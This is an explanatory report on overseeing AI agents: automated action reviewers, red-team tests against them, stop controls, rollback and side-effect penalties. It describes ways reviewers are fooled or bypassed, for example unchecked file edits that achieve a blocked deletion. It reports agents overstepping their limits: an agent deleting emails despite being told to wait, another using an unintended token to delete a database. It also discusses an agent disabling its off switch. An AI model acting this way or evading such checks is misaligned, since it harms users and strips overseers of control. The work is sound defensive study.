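Codex interrupts the agent after three rejections in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a rejection, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too. This is close to the approval a payment should have, which is valid once and only for the exact inputs.

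Auto-review rejected 90.3% of the harmful actions in synthetic cases where an agent overstepped its task. Trębacz and colleagues do not compare this with human reviewers on the same cases, so we can't tell from OpenAI's figures whether the software does better than the people it replaces. They also report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee. Harm that an agent does inside the sandbox doesn't trigger a review.

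OpenAI advises developers who get too many reviews to improve the sandbox first, for example by adding a folder the agent regularly needs. Broad exceptions would remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to protect.

### Real sessions and outside testers

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by having a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. It included only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. The model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting records from a live database. Among these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested.

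These are shares of flagged sessions, so they could differ even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 sessions in each mode caused serious harm and the safety systems flagged all ten. If they also flagged 149 other sessions under manual approval and 407 under auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% (10 of 159) and 2.4% (10 of 417). This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and so contain more minor things to flag. The bias could also run the other way and make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it is. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was. Harm per 10,000 sessions of similar work would be a better measure of the modes' relative safety.

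Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks over two weeks. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. The miss rate across all test cases fell from 12% to 7%, but those cases included attacks Anthropic had used to make the improvements. The results on a separate set that Anthropic never received are more informative. On that set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If it had originally missed 12% of this set too, it would now miss just under 8%, so the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

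Anthropic commissioned a second outside test, in which Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the safeguards off. The models resisted almost every attack without a reviewer, so it is hard to credit the reviewer with the result. The reviewer's benefit is easier to see in OpenAI's product, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

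On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set a different mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, with exceptions such as the configuration for US health data.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although people missed 86% of the dangerous commands in an experiment. The experiment measured ordinary reviewers answering a stream of prompts, and Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. How much such a careful reviewer would catch is unknown because none of Anthropic's tests measured it.

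### When the harmful action resembles the request

Anthropic sells the product it tested, and it chose the commands, the testers and the comparison. The testers were not working on their own projects. Project owners would have had more to lose, and might have noticed that a command threatened something they cared about. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

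The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that approval fatigue is real. But he notes that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of its defences. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

The choice of clearly dangerous commands probably matters most. A command unrelated to the task is much easier to recognise than an action that is close to what the user requested but goes too far. Most of the misses among Anthropic's 52 real cases were actions that went too far in this way. The classifier had usually identified the danger, but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the change's shared history.

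Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on cases like this. They wrote 128 requests for maintenance work, such as cancelling old computing jobs, and varied how vague and risky the requests were. Each test environment contained items the user was entitled to change alongside similar ones that belonged to somebody else or were off limits. An agent asked to cancel "my stale job" might cancel a colleague's.

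The agent attempted 142 unauthorised changes, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81.0%. It allowed 51 of these without checking them because they were edits to files inside the project folder. Of the 91 unauthorised changes it did check, it allowed 64, or 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 legitimate changes it checked.

The edits went unchecked because auto mode's design assumes that such edits are routine programming. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting or cancelling something, it often edited the file in which the system kept its list of items, which had the same effect. An invoice company could have the same problem if its reviewer checked payment calls but ignored edits to a file of payments that the bank collects every night.

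| Test | Harmful actions | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | People 13.6%, auto mode 89% |
| Anthropic, staff sessions | 52 real actions beyond the user's wishes | Auto mode 83% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic actions beyond the user's wishes | Auto-review 90.3% |
| Ji and colleagues | Unauthorised changes similar to authorised ones | Auto mode 29.7% of those it checked, 19.0% of all |

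The table shows that an automated reviewer has no single catch rate. A company needs to know how the reviewer performs on the mistakes its own agent is likely to make, which will often resemble the task the agent was given. The table does not rank the products, because the cases and versions differ. Ji and colleagues emphasize that their stress test is not comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, and they ran it before the improvements of summer 2026.

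Companies' self-tests rarely show how well people and software catch harmful actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) criticises these tests for covering one agent on a closed set of cases. Its benchmark measures how agents go beyond what harmless requests ask for, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four products. Automated reviewers could be tested on a comparable set of cases.

An agent and its reviewer may also share blind spots. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model that Anthropic had described as the basis of its classifier. If a model takes "the stale jobs" to include a colleague's jobs when it acts, it may read the phrase the same way when it reviews. Hiding the agent's explanations keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer, but two copies of a model can still make the same mistake. The results don't separate the effect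 of shared blind spots from the difficulty of the requests. Repeating the test with a reviewer model from another developer would help distinguish them.

### Blocking an action or asking a person

An automated reviewer that finds a suspicious action can block it or ask a person to decide. If it asks, the person may approve most of the actions it would have blocked. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. If auto mode had passed those 937 to the same testers as ordinary prompts, they would have stopped only 137 dangerous commands, 6 fewer than they stopped with no reviewer. A prompt that included the reviewer's objection would probably do better, though Anthropic did not test one.

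In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a reviewer that asks the user. The study had 113 participants in the United States, none of whom worked in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

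One group approved or denied all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. For another group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10 to the participant. These included all 7 unrequested actions, but participants blocked only 53.9% of those. Reducing the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore brought no visible improvement. The session may have been too short for much fatigue to set in, and participants couldn't tell from the prompts that the model had singled out the action.

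Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. The participants' only job was to supervise the assistant, and their prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones, which is closer to what a clerk at the invoice company would experience.

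The result also depends on which actions count as harmful. Yan counts an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, but many users would be glad of such a call, and 30 of the 34 people who saw every action approved it. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions, still well short of the 98% that OpenAI's estimate for Operator requires.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category, participants chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the assistant was about to act. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, while the group that saw every action approved 40%. Overall, they blocked about 40% of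 unrequested actions.

Yan cautions that this group's prompts depended on its rules, so the approval rates can't be compared cleanly. Some of its members also joined after random assignment had ended. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that rules protect people just because they wrote them. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, even though one group let through considerably more than the others. A company therefore can't judge how well a gate works by asking reviewers whether they feel in control.

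An automated reviewer that detects a possibly forged account number should hold the invoice agent's payment until the clerk has phoned the supplier. A false alarm would delay the payment by a few hours. With only a routine approval prompt, the clerk might approve a forged invoice without checking it, especially if she had already approved eighty prompts that day.

### What a reviewer needs besides a button

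Data & Society, a research institute, studied human oversight in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can carry out ordinary research tasks. Based on this fieldwork, Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that effective oversight requires four things: adequate knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over how it works, and the ability to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three because a pause button is of little use to people who can't tell when to press it.

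An approval prompt mainly gives the reviewer a chance to intervene. It may not show what the command does, how the agent arrived at it or which errors the agent tends to make. Passi and Singh attribute this lack of information partly to convenience, since adding a prompt is easier for a developer than designing a usable account of the agent's work. A complete record can also be hard to use. In a test they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about presidents' birthplaces, and a user would have had to read 7,230 words to check the work.

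In one laboratory task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures. The fly it used happened to be typical, so the result fell within the permitted range. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the agent would have passed if the scientists had looked only at the output.

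Another possible error could occur in an analysis of when a fly's leg is on the ground. One common programming environment numbers data from zero and another from one. An agent that overlooks this attaches every label to the wrong video frame, but the program still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

Neither mistake involves deleting anything or sending anything outside, so an automated reviewer looking for destruction or leaks has no reason to block the agent. A person would also have little reason to reject the individual steps. The invoice agent could make a similar mistake by matching an invoice to the wrong order for the same amount. The payment would be correct, but the company's records would list an order it had already paid for as unpaid. To catch this kind of mistake, someone who knows how the work should be done has to check the agent's method.

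The fieldwork shows how such errors escape notice, but not how common they are. Its subjects were a small number of scientists testing agents on prepared tasks. They had more expertise, and more professional interest in finding faults, than most people who approve an agent's actions.

Passi and Singh hold the companies that build and deploy agents responsible for meeting the four conditions. Deployers should give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Otherwise, reviewers become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

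At the invoice company, the manager who approves large payments would need to know which suppliers' invoices the agent often misreads. She would also need a screen that shows the right context, the authority to suspend automatic payments to a supplier, and time to make a phone call without being reprimanded if the payment then went out a day late.

The company could check whether this works by using Anthropic's method. Every few weeks, it could add a fake payment request with a changed account number to the manager's queue, blocked from reaching the bank. If she approved most of these, the company would learn that her approval gave little protection before a real forgery arrived.

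## How can a running agent be watched, stopped and its effects undone?

Approval gates and automated reviewers let some harmful actions through, so a company also has to notice trouble while an agent is working, stop the agent and repair what it has done. A clerk who sees the invoice agent change the wrong supplier's record can still prevent a wrong payment if she has a working stop control and a copy of the old account number.

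### How closely people watch

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents in ordinary use, based on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session. The rest come from agents that customers built on its models, where it can analyse only single tool calls. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the records rather than reading them itself.

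The study divides Claude Code's work into turns, which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of turns last less than about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, fewer than one turn in a thousand lasted over 25 minutes, but by early January 2026, more than one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

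The data fit that explanation, but they don't show how good the supervision is. New users can reject an action at the approval prompt, so they have less reason to interrupt. Once they switch the prompts off, they may interrupt some actions they would have rejected, so the interruption rate can rise even if users stop the agent no more often overall. The rate also depends on how long turns last. A user who interrupts about once every 20 minutes of agent work would interrupt 5% of one-minute turns and 9% of turns lasting just under two minutes, without watching any more closely. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

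Few of the common reasons users interrupt Claude are obviously connected with harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't separate these from the rest. The study also doesn't count the harmful actions that nobody interrupted, which one would need to know to judge the supervision.

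Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% were to get approval before acting. This suggests that the model can recognise some of its own uncertainty. But an agent that is confident and wrong won't stop to ask, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may also ask needlessly or at the wrong moments.

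Among the agents that customers built, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes judged that a person was involved when no one was. Programmers' habits may also be a poor guide to other work. A programmer can run the agent's code to see whether it works, but a clerk may not learn that an account number was wrong until the real supplier complains.

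### Five ways to intervene

A person who notices a problem can intervene in several ways, which differ in what the agent can still do afterwards.

| Intervention | Effect | When the invoice company might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | The agent receives a new instruction and continues | It is matching invoices to last year's orders |
| Slow down | Software delays each tool call | It is changing supplier records unusually fast |
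| Pause | The agent stops and software saves its progress | A clerk needs an hour to reach a supplier by phone |
| Revoke one credential | The agent loses one kind of access but keeps the rest | Its payments look wrong, but its matching is fine |
| End the run | All the agent's work stops for good | An attacker has taken control of it |

Redirecting works only if the model follows the new instruction. A deployer can use ordinary software for the other four. Shavit and colleagues want users to be able to halt one category of actions, for example by revoking access to financial credentials, and to shut the agent down entirely. Revoking a credential is more precise, but it fails if the agent has another way in, such as the stray token in the PocketOS case.

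Slowing an agent down can limit damage more than a faster stop button. If an agent makes *r* wrong changes per second, and a person needs *t₁* seconds to notice and *t₂* seconds to stop it, the number of wrong changes is:

*N = r × (t₁ + t₂)*

Suppose the invoice agent overwrites two supplier records per second, and a clerk needs 60 seconds to notice and another 30 to stop it. She then has 180 records to repair. An instant stop would reduce this to 120, and limiting the agent to one change every ten seconds would reduce it to 9. Neither a faster stop nor a rate limit helps when a single call does all the damage, as at PocketOS.

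*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) orders interventions on a running agent by severity. The framework first slows individual tool calls, then pauses the agent, then isolates it from sensitive resources, and in critical cases uses a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. Separate monitors, called guardian agents, look for rule violations or unusual behaviour, so the company doesn't have to rely on the agent's own reports. After an incident, the agent can continue in a read-only mode while the software quarantines the tool or data source involved.

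Graded steps make false alarms less disruptive, as auto mode does by letting an agent continue after a blocked call. An invoice agent that has been slowed down still finishes its work, so the company can act on weak signs of trouble instead of waiting for stronger evidence.

Khan and colleagues also want deployers to set a maximum time for stopping an agent. In their example, if a hospital agent tries to open patient records without consent, the software might have to stop it within 200 milliseconds in at least 99.9% of cases. No person can react that fast, so software would also have to detect the attempt. The numbers are only illustrative, and the paper includes a plan for testing the framework but no results.

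Shavit and colleagues suggest automatic shutdowns modelled on stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. The invoice company could have its agent pause after changing three suppliers' bank details in an hour. This rule is crude, but it works overnight, when no clerk is watching.

### The agent that did not stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that she had been unable to use her phone to stop OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was running on a Mac Mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest which emails in a personal inbox to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue told it twice to stop, in different words, then ran to the computer and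 shut down its processes.

The agent had probably lost the instruction to wait. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, the agent's software replaces older text with a summary (compaction), which can omit details. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger this. PC Gamer quotes her as saying that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a "toy inbox", which was presumably too small to trigger it.

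Yue's orders to stop failed for a different reason. OpenClaw's software aborted a run when the user sent just the word "stop". Her screenshots show variations on that word and the message "do not do that", but never "stop" on its own. The software apparently passed these messages to the model as ordinary conversation, and the model continued with its task.

OpenClaw's developers soon released a test version that also recognised "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that", but only if the message contained nothing else. OpenClaw's documentation now lists twenty English phrases, including "halt" and "interrupt". At least one of Yue's messages would have matched the longer list, but a message such as "stop deleting my emails" still would not.

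The account rests on Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that the event was not real. Reports also differ on the damage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. OpenClaw's developers did change its stop phrases, so they at least saw something to fix.

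If the account is accurate, Yue lacked a stop button on her phone at that moment that worked regardless of what she typed. Earlier, an approval gate in the software would have held the deletions even after the model had lost her instruction. The agent later apologised and said it would save her request as a permanent rule. A rule in the agent's memory file survives compaction, but it works only if the model follows it.

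### Stopping every part of the agent

A stop control should work independently of the model's reasoning because the model may have lost an instruction, misunderstood the user or followed text planted by an attacker. Shavit and colleagues also consider that a system might come to treat its own survival as a means to its goal. They say an agent should be unable to block or tamper with a user's attempt to shut it down.

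One simple design puts the stop control in the software that carries out tool calls. Before each call, this software checks a setting that the clerk can change but the agent cannot. After she presses the stop button, the model may keep generating requests, but the software no longer sends them to the bank or the accounting system.

This may still miss part of the agent, because many agents start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle parts of a task. The invoice agent might start one for domestic suppliers and another for foreign ones. If the clerk's button stops only the main agent, the sub-agent for foreign suppliers could keep paying invoices. Shavit and colleagues say that the original user should be able to shut down every sub-agent.

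OpenClaw's documentation shows that a stop command can leave some agents running. Typing "/stop" in the chat ends the session's work, clears its queue of waiting tasks and cancels its sub-agents. An ordinary abort command that other software sends without a run number leaves the sub-agents running. If "/stop" can't cancel everything, it reports an error instead of success. Without that report, a user could reasonably believe that everything had stopped.

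A deployer can also give each sub-agent a temporary credential that depends on the main agent's. Revoking the main credential then cuts off every sub-agent, including any that the stop command missed. Revocation should also stop tasks the agent has scheduled for later, such as a payment due on Friday.

Sometimes the user can't stop the agent, or doesn't want to. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the system deployer, and the operator of the data centre where the agent runs, should also be able to stop it. To do that, they would need to know roughly what each agent is doing, which could intrude on users' privacy. A data centre operator could end the invoice agent's run but would not know which suppliers' records it had left half-changed.

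### Why stopping halfway can do harm

An agent that stops in the middle of a task may leave things worse than if it had never started. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting of five people and has sent only two invitations when someone turns it off. Two people now expect a meeting that the other three know nothing about.

The proposed remedy is for the agent to prepare a fallback procedure before it begins. In this case, it would set up a script that automatically notifies anyone already invited that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not take place. The agent has to do this in advance because it can't do anything once it is off. The script also helps if the agent crashes or loses its internet connection.

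The software should record each invitation as the agent sends it, so that the fallback script can look up which ones were sent. The script also needs its own permission to send messages, since the user may have revoked the agent's. This permission can be narrow, for example allowing only one fixed message to people on the list of invitees.

Fallbacks get harder to prepare as tasks get more complicated. Shavit and colleagues expect that some will require judgement, perhaps from a second agent, but they don't settle where that approach might fail. They also accept that in a few cases stopping an agent does more harm than letting it continue, such as when a malfunctioning agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

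Another fallback is to hand the work to people, but this depends on how many are available. Shavit and colleagues describe a company where a few employees handle the 1% of cases in which its loan approval chatbots fail. If a fault disables all the chatbots at once, the same employees face a hundred times as much work and loan approvals stop. A company that tests its stop button should therefore also test whether its staff can do the agent's work for a day.

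### Checkpoints and compensating actions

The company can reverse steps an agent has already completed in two main ways. It can return to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a system's state, such as the supplier list at nine o'clock. It can also take a compensating action, which is a new step that cancels the effect of an earlier one. For example, it can cancel an order, although the supplier will still have received the order.

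Returning to a checkpoint is simple, but it can erase other people's work. If a clerk corrected ten addresses in the supplier list after the nine o'clock checkpoint, restoring the list would undo her corrections along with the agent's mistakes. A compensating action can reverse the agent's changes without undoing hers.

Restoring the agent's own checkpoint can also make it repeat an action. If the agent paid an invoice at 9:40 and the company then restores the agent's state from 9:30, the agent will have no record of the payment and may pay again. It should check with the bank for recent payments before resuming.

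Software engineers call a series of steps a "saga" when each step has a compensating action that undoes it. If the third step fails, the software reverses the second and then the first, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Some agent developers apply the same idea to groups of steps, so that a person can undo everything the agent did for one supplier with a single command. Without grouping, a clerk might restore the supplier's bank account number but overlook that the agent also changed the email address for payment notices.

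Compensating actions can fail too. The accounting system may be offline, or a lost reply may leave it unclear whether the reversal worked. A reversal should therefore be safe to run twice. Setting the account number back to its old value is safe to repeat, but repeating "add €1,450 to the balance" would add the money twice.

### An invoice run that stops before payment

Suppose a forged invoice for €1,450 arrives with new bank details, and the company does not yet require a clerk to phone the supplier before the agent uses a changed account. The agent matches the invoice to an order, changes the supplier's account number and emails the supplier a notice of the change. The clerk sees the notice and presses stop before the agent pays.

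The agent is no longer running, but the forged account number is still in the supplier's record. Every Friday the accounting system pays all invoices that clerks have entered by hand. If one of those is a genuine invoice for €9,000 from the same supplier, the money will go to the forger.

The company could have prepared the following reversals:

| Step | State when the clerk presses stop | Prepared reversal |
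|---|---|---|
| Match the invoice to an order | Done | Remove the match and reopen the order |
| Change the account number | Done | Restore the old number |
| Email the supplier | Done | Send a correction to the address on file before the invoice arrived |
| Pay €1,450 | Apparently not started | Cancel the payment if the bank has it |

The software should first block all payments to this supplier, including Friday's, because another system could otherwise pay the forged account while the reversals are running. The software should then check with the bank whether a payment request has arrived, since the agent may have sent one in the last second before the clerk pressed stop. The agent's record would show no payment if the bank had not yet replied.

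After that, the software reverses the completed steps, starting with the last. Before restoring the old account number, it checks that the record still contains the number the agent entered. If a colleague has since changed it, the software should leave the record alone and alert the clerk. This works only if the software saved the old number before the agent overwrote it.

Finally, the clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file. If the new account is genuine, she can enter it again and release the payment, and the false alarm has taken little more than the time for a phone call. The agent's remaining invoices go to her queue, with a list of the ones it has finished, so that she doesn't miss any or pay any twice.

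### Effects that nobody can undo

The correction in the example doesn't remove the first email. Whoever received it has read that the company changed the account number, and if the agent sent it to an address on the forged invoice, the forger now knows that the fraud is working. People may also act on a message before the correction arrives, for example by shipping goods or booking a flight. If an agent discloses data, the company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make someone forget a customer's medical history.

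Other effects can be reversed only with someone else's help. A bank may be able to recall a payment if the money is still in the recipient's account. PocketOS recovered its data because its cloud provider could restore it.

Anthropic found that 0.8% of its customers' agents' tool calls appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. Nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. An agent that pays suppliers would make a much higher share of irreversible calls. Claude judged the reversibility of each call separately, so the figure doesn't show whether a series of reversible calls had a lasting effect. Some of the calls may have come from tests and had no real effects.

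A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a short time. If the company's software had held the agent's emails in an outbox for ten minutes, the clerk could have deleted the notice to the supplier before anyone read it. Shavit and colleagues say that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. An email is hard to reverse once it leaves the outbox, so someone should approve it first if its contents are sensitive.

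## What should an agent do when its instructions leave a choice open?

An agent that chooses cautiously leaves people less to stop and undo. Its instructions rarely cover every choice. When a clerk tells the invoice agent to pay this week's invoices, she doesn't say what to do if one supplier appears in the records twice, under slightly different names and with different bank accounts. The agent could merge the two records, tell the clerk about them or leave them as they are.

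In a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that an agent with no specific knowledge of the user's wishes should lean towards actions that are "the least disruptive ones possible, while still achieving the agent's goal". Without the requirement to achieve the goal, an agent could follow the rule by doing nothing.

Longer instructions would still leave gaps. As Shavit and colleagues note, users don't want to recount their lives to an agent before it helps them bake a cake. Even a patient user would leave things out, because many preferences only matter in situations the user hasn't foreseen. The clerk has never written down what to do about duplicate suppliers because she would deal with one when she came across it.

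The white paper therefore recommends giving agents common-sense background preferences, such as assuming that users would rather not have their money spent. A user can usually override these with a specific request. If the clerk asks the agent to merge duplicate suppliers, merging them is the task rather than a side effect.

### What makes an action disruptive

Shavit and colleagues don't define "disruptive", so a deployer who wants to test or enforce the default has to break the word into properties that people or software can check. Five properties cover most cases: whether someone can reverse the action, how many systems and people it affects, how much money it spends, what data it exposes, and what new access the agent gains.

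Some risks of an action are easy to check from the tool call. A payment request contains the amount, and an email contains the list of recipients. The deployer can record in advance which tools make changes that are hard to reverse, and software can compare the credentials an agent uses with the ones the deployer issued. Data exposure is harder to check, because someone has to know what is in an attached file and who may read it.

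The properties can also conflict. Before deleting an old database, an agent could spend €20 on storing a backup, which would make the deletion reversible but create another copy of customer data. A single disruption score would hide this trade-off. A company might instead let the agent spend small amounts to make a change reversible, and have it stop before any action that would give it new access.

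Agents have already caused serious damage that their tasks did not call for. *Overeager Coding Agents* reports that a Replit coding agent destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task in July 2025. The founder of PocketOS has given a more detailed account of the deletion there. When the agent found mismatched credentials, it could have reported them and waited, without changing anything. Instead, it used the stray token, which gave it access nobody had intended, and deleted the database, which affected PocketOS's customers and was hard to reverse. The deletion was a poor choice on three of the five properties, so a general default would have counted against it even without a specific rule about databases.

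### Penalties for side effects

The idea has a longer history in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer writes a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each situation. If the function rewards a factory robot only for delivering parts, the robot has no reason to avoid spilling paint or breaking a machine on the way.

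One remedy is to subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward. *Be Considerate* (2021) gives the general form of several earlier proposals:

*reward − β × d(s, s′)*

Here *s* is the state of the world after the action and *s′* is a state to compare it with, called the baseline. The function *d* measures how far apart they are, and *β* sets how much the difference counts.

It is not obvious how to measure disruption. Moving every chair in an office changes more objects than erasing one hard disk, but it does less harm. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Breaking a factory machine would count as a large change because it would interfere with making almost any product. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably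 preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if the designer wrote the reward function badly.

The method replaces the ordinary reward with:

*R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × P(s, a) / S(s)*

*P(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|*

*S(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)*

- *s* is the current situation, *a* is the action and ∅ means doing nothing.
- *R* is the ordinary reward for the task, and *R′* is the reward after the penalty.
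- *Q₁* to *Qₙ* belong to *n* other goals that the designer adds. Each gives the total reward the agent could still collect for that goal if it took the action and then pursued the goal as well as possible.
- *P* adds up the changes in those totals, compared with doing nothing.
- *S* puts the penalty on a common scale, so that it doesn't depend on the units of the other goals.
- *λ* (lambda) sets how cautious the agent is.

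Suppose the invoice agent is asked to tidy the supplier list and finds the two records. Merging them would overwrite the newer record's bank account with the older one's. The values below are invented.

| | Do nothing | Flag | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward *R* | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| *Q₁*: pay the account on the older record | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| *Q₂*: pay the account on the newer record | 8 | 8 | 0 |
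| *Q₃*: report total spending on this supplier | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Penalty *P* | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The scale *S* is 8 + 8 + 4 = 20. With *λ* at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, merging scores 1 − 0.67 × 10/20 = 0.665. Flagging scores 0.8 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent flags the records. If *λ* were below 0.4, it would merge them.

Merging makes it easier to report total spending, but the formula adds this improvement to the penalty. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be switched off can keep all its abilities by disabling the switch, which is a gain compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it.

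### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent starts, gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would happen without it. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with this baseline blocked a pallet that was moving towards a person, although its task was only to reach a goal.

Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, but this can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a side effect, and the robot is penalized for as long as the vase exists. After collecting its reward, the robot can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

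Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the rescue counts only once. This baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent has two steps to disable its off-switch, disabling it at the first barely differs from waiting, because the agent could still do it at the second. With the paper's settings, the penalty before scaling would be 1, compared with 250 if the baseline were an agent that had been switched off. To catch such effects, the agent has to simulate several steps ahead, which requires a good model of its environment.

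With such a model, the method passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests in small grid worlds, while an agent without a penalty passed two. The designers didn't have to choose the other goals carefully, because five random ones were enough. However, when *λ* was above 1, the agent was too cautious to complete any task that ended the run, because the penalty for ending it was larger than the reward.

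*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports mixed results in a larger game. In one task, the method reduced side effects to 27.8% of those caused by an agent without a penalty. In another, it reduced them only to about three quarters, and a simpler penalty on any change to the environment worked much better.

The formula is hard to apply to an agent with access to email and a bank account, because nobody can calculate how each action would affect the agent's ability to achieve every other goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language models by replacing these calculations with scores from other models or simple checks. In most current products, the default consists of written rules and software settings.

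### Written rules and product settings

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 says the model should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). It also recommends controlling side effects to limit the damage from mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents have to fill in some missing details themselves, while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave.

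A model developer can train a model to follow such rules, and a deployer can add others to the system prompt. These measures make disruptive actions less likely but don't rule them out, as Operator's missed confirmations showed.

Product settings can enforce parts of the default, provided that the agent can't change them.

| Setting | Effect on the invoice agent | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|
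| Read-only access | It can compare supplier records but not edit them | The accounting system rejects edits from the agent's login |
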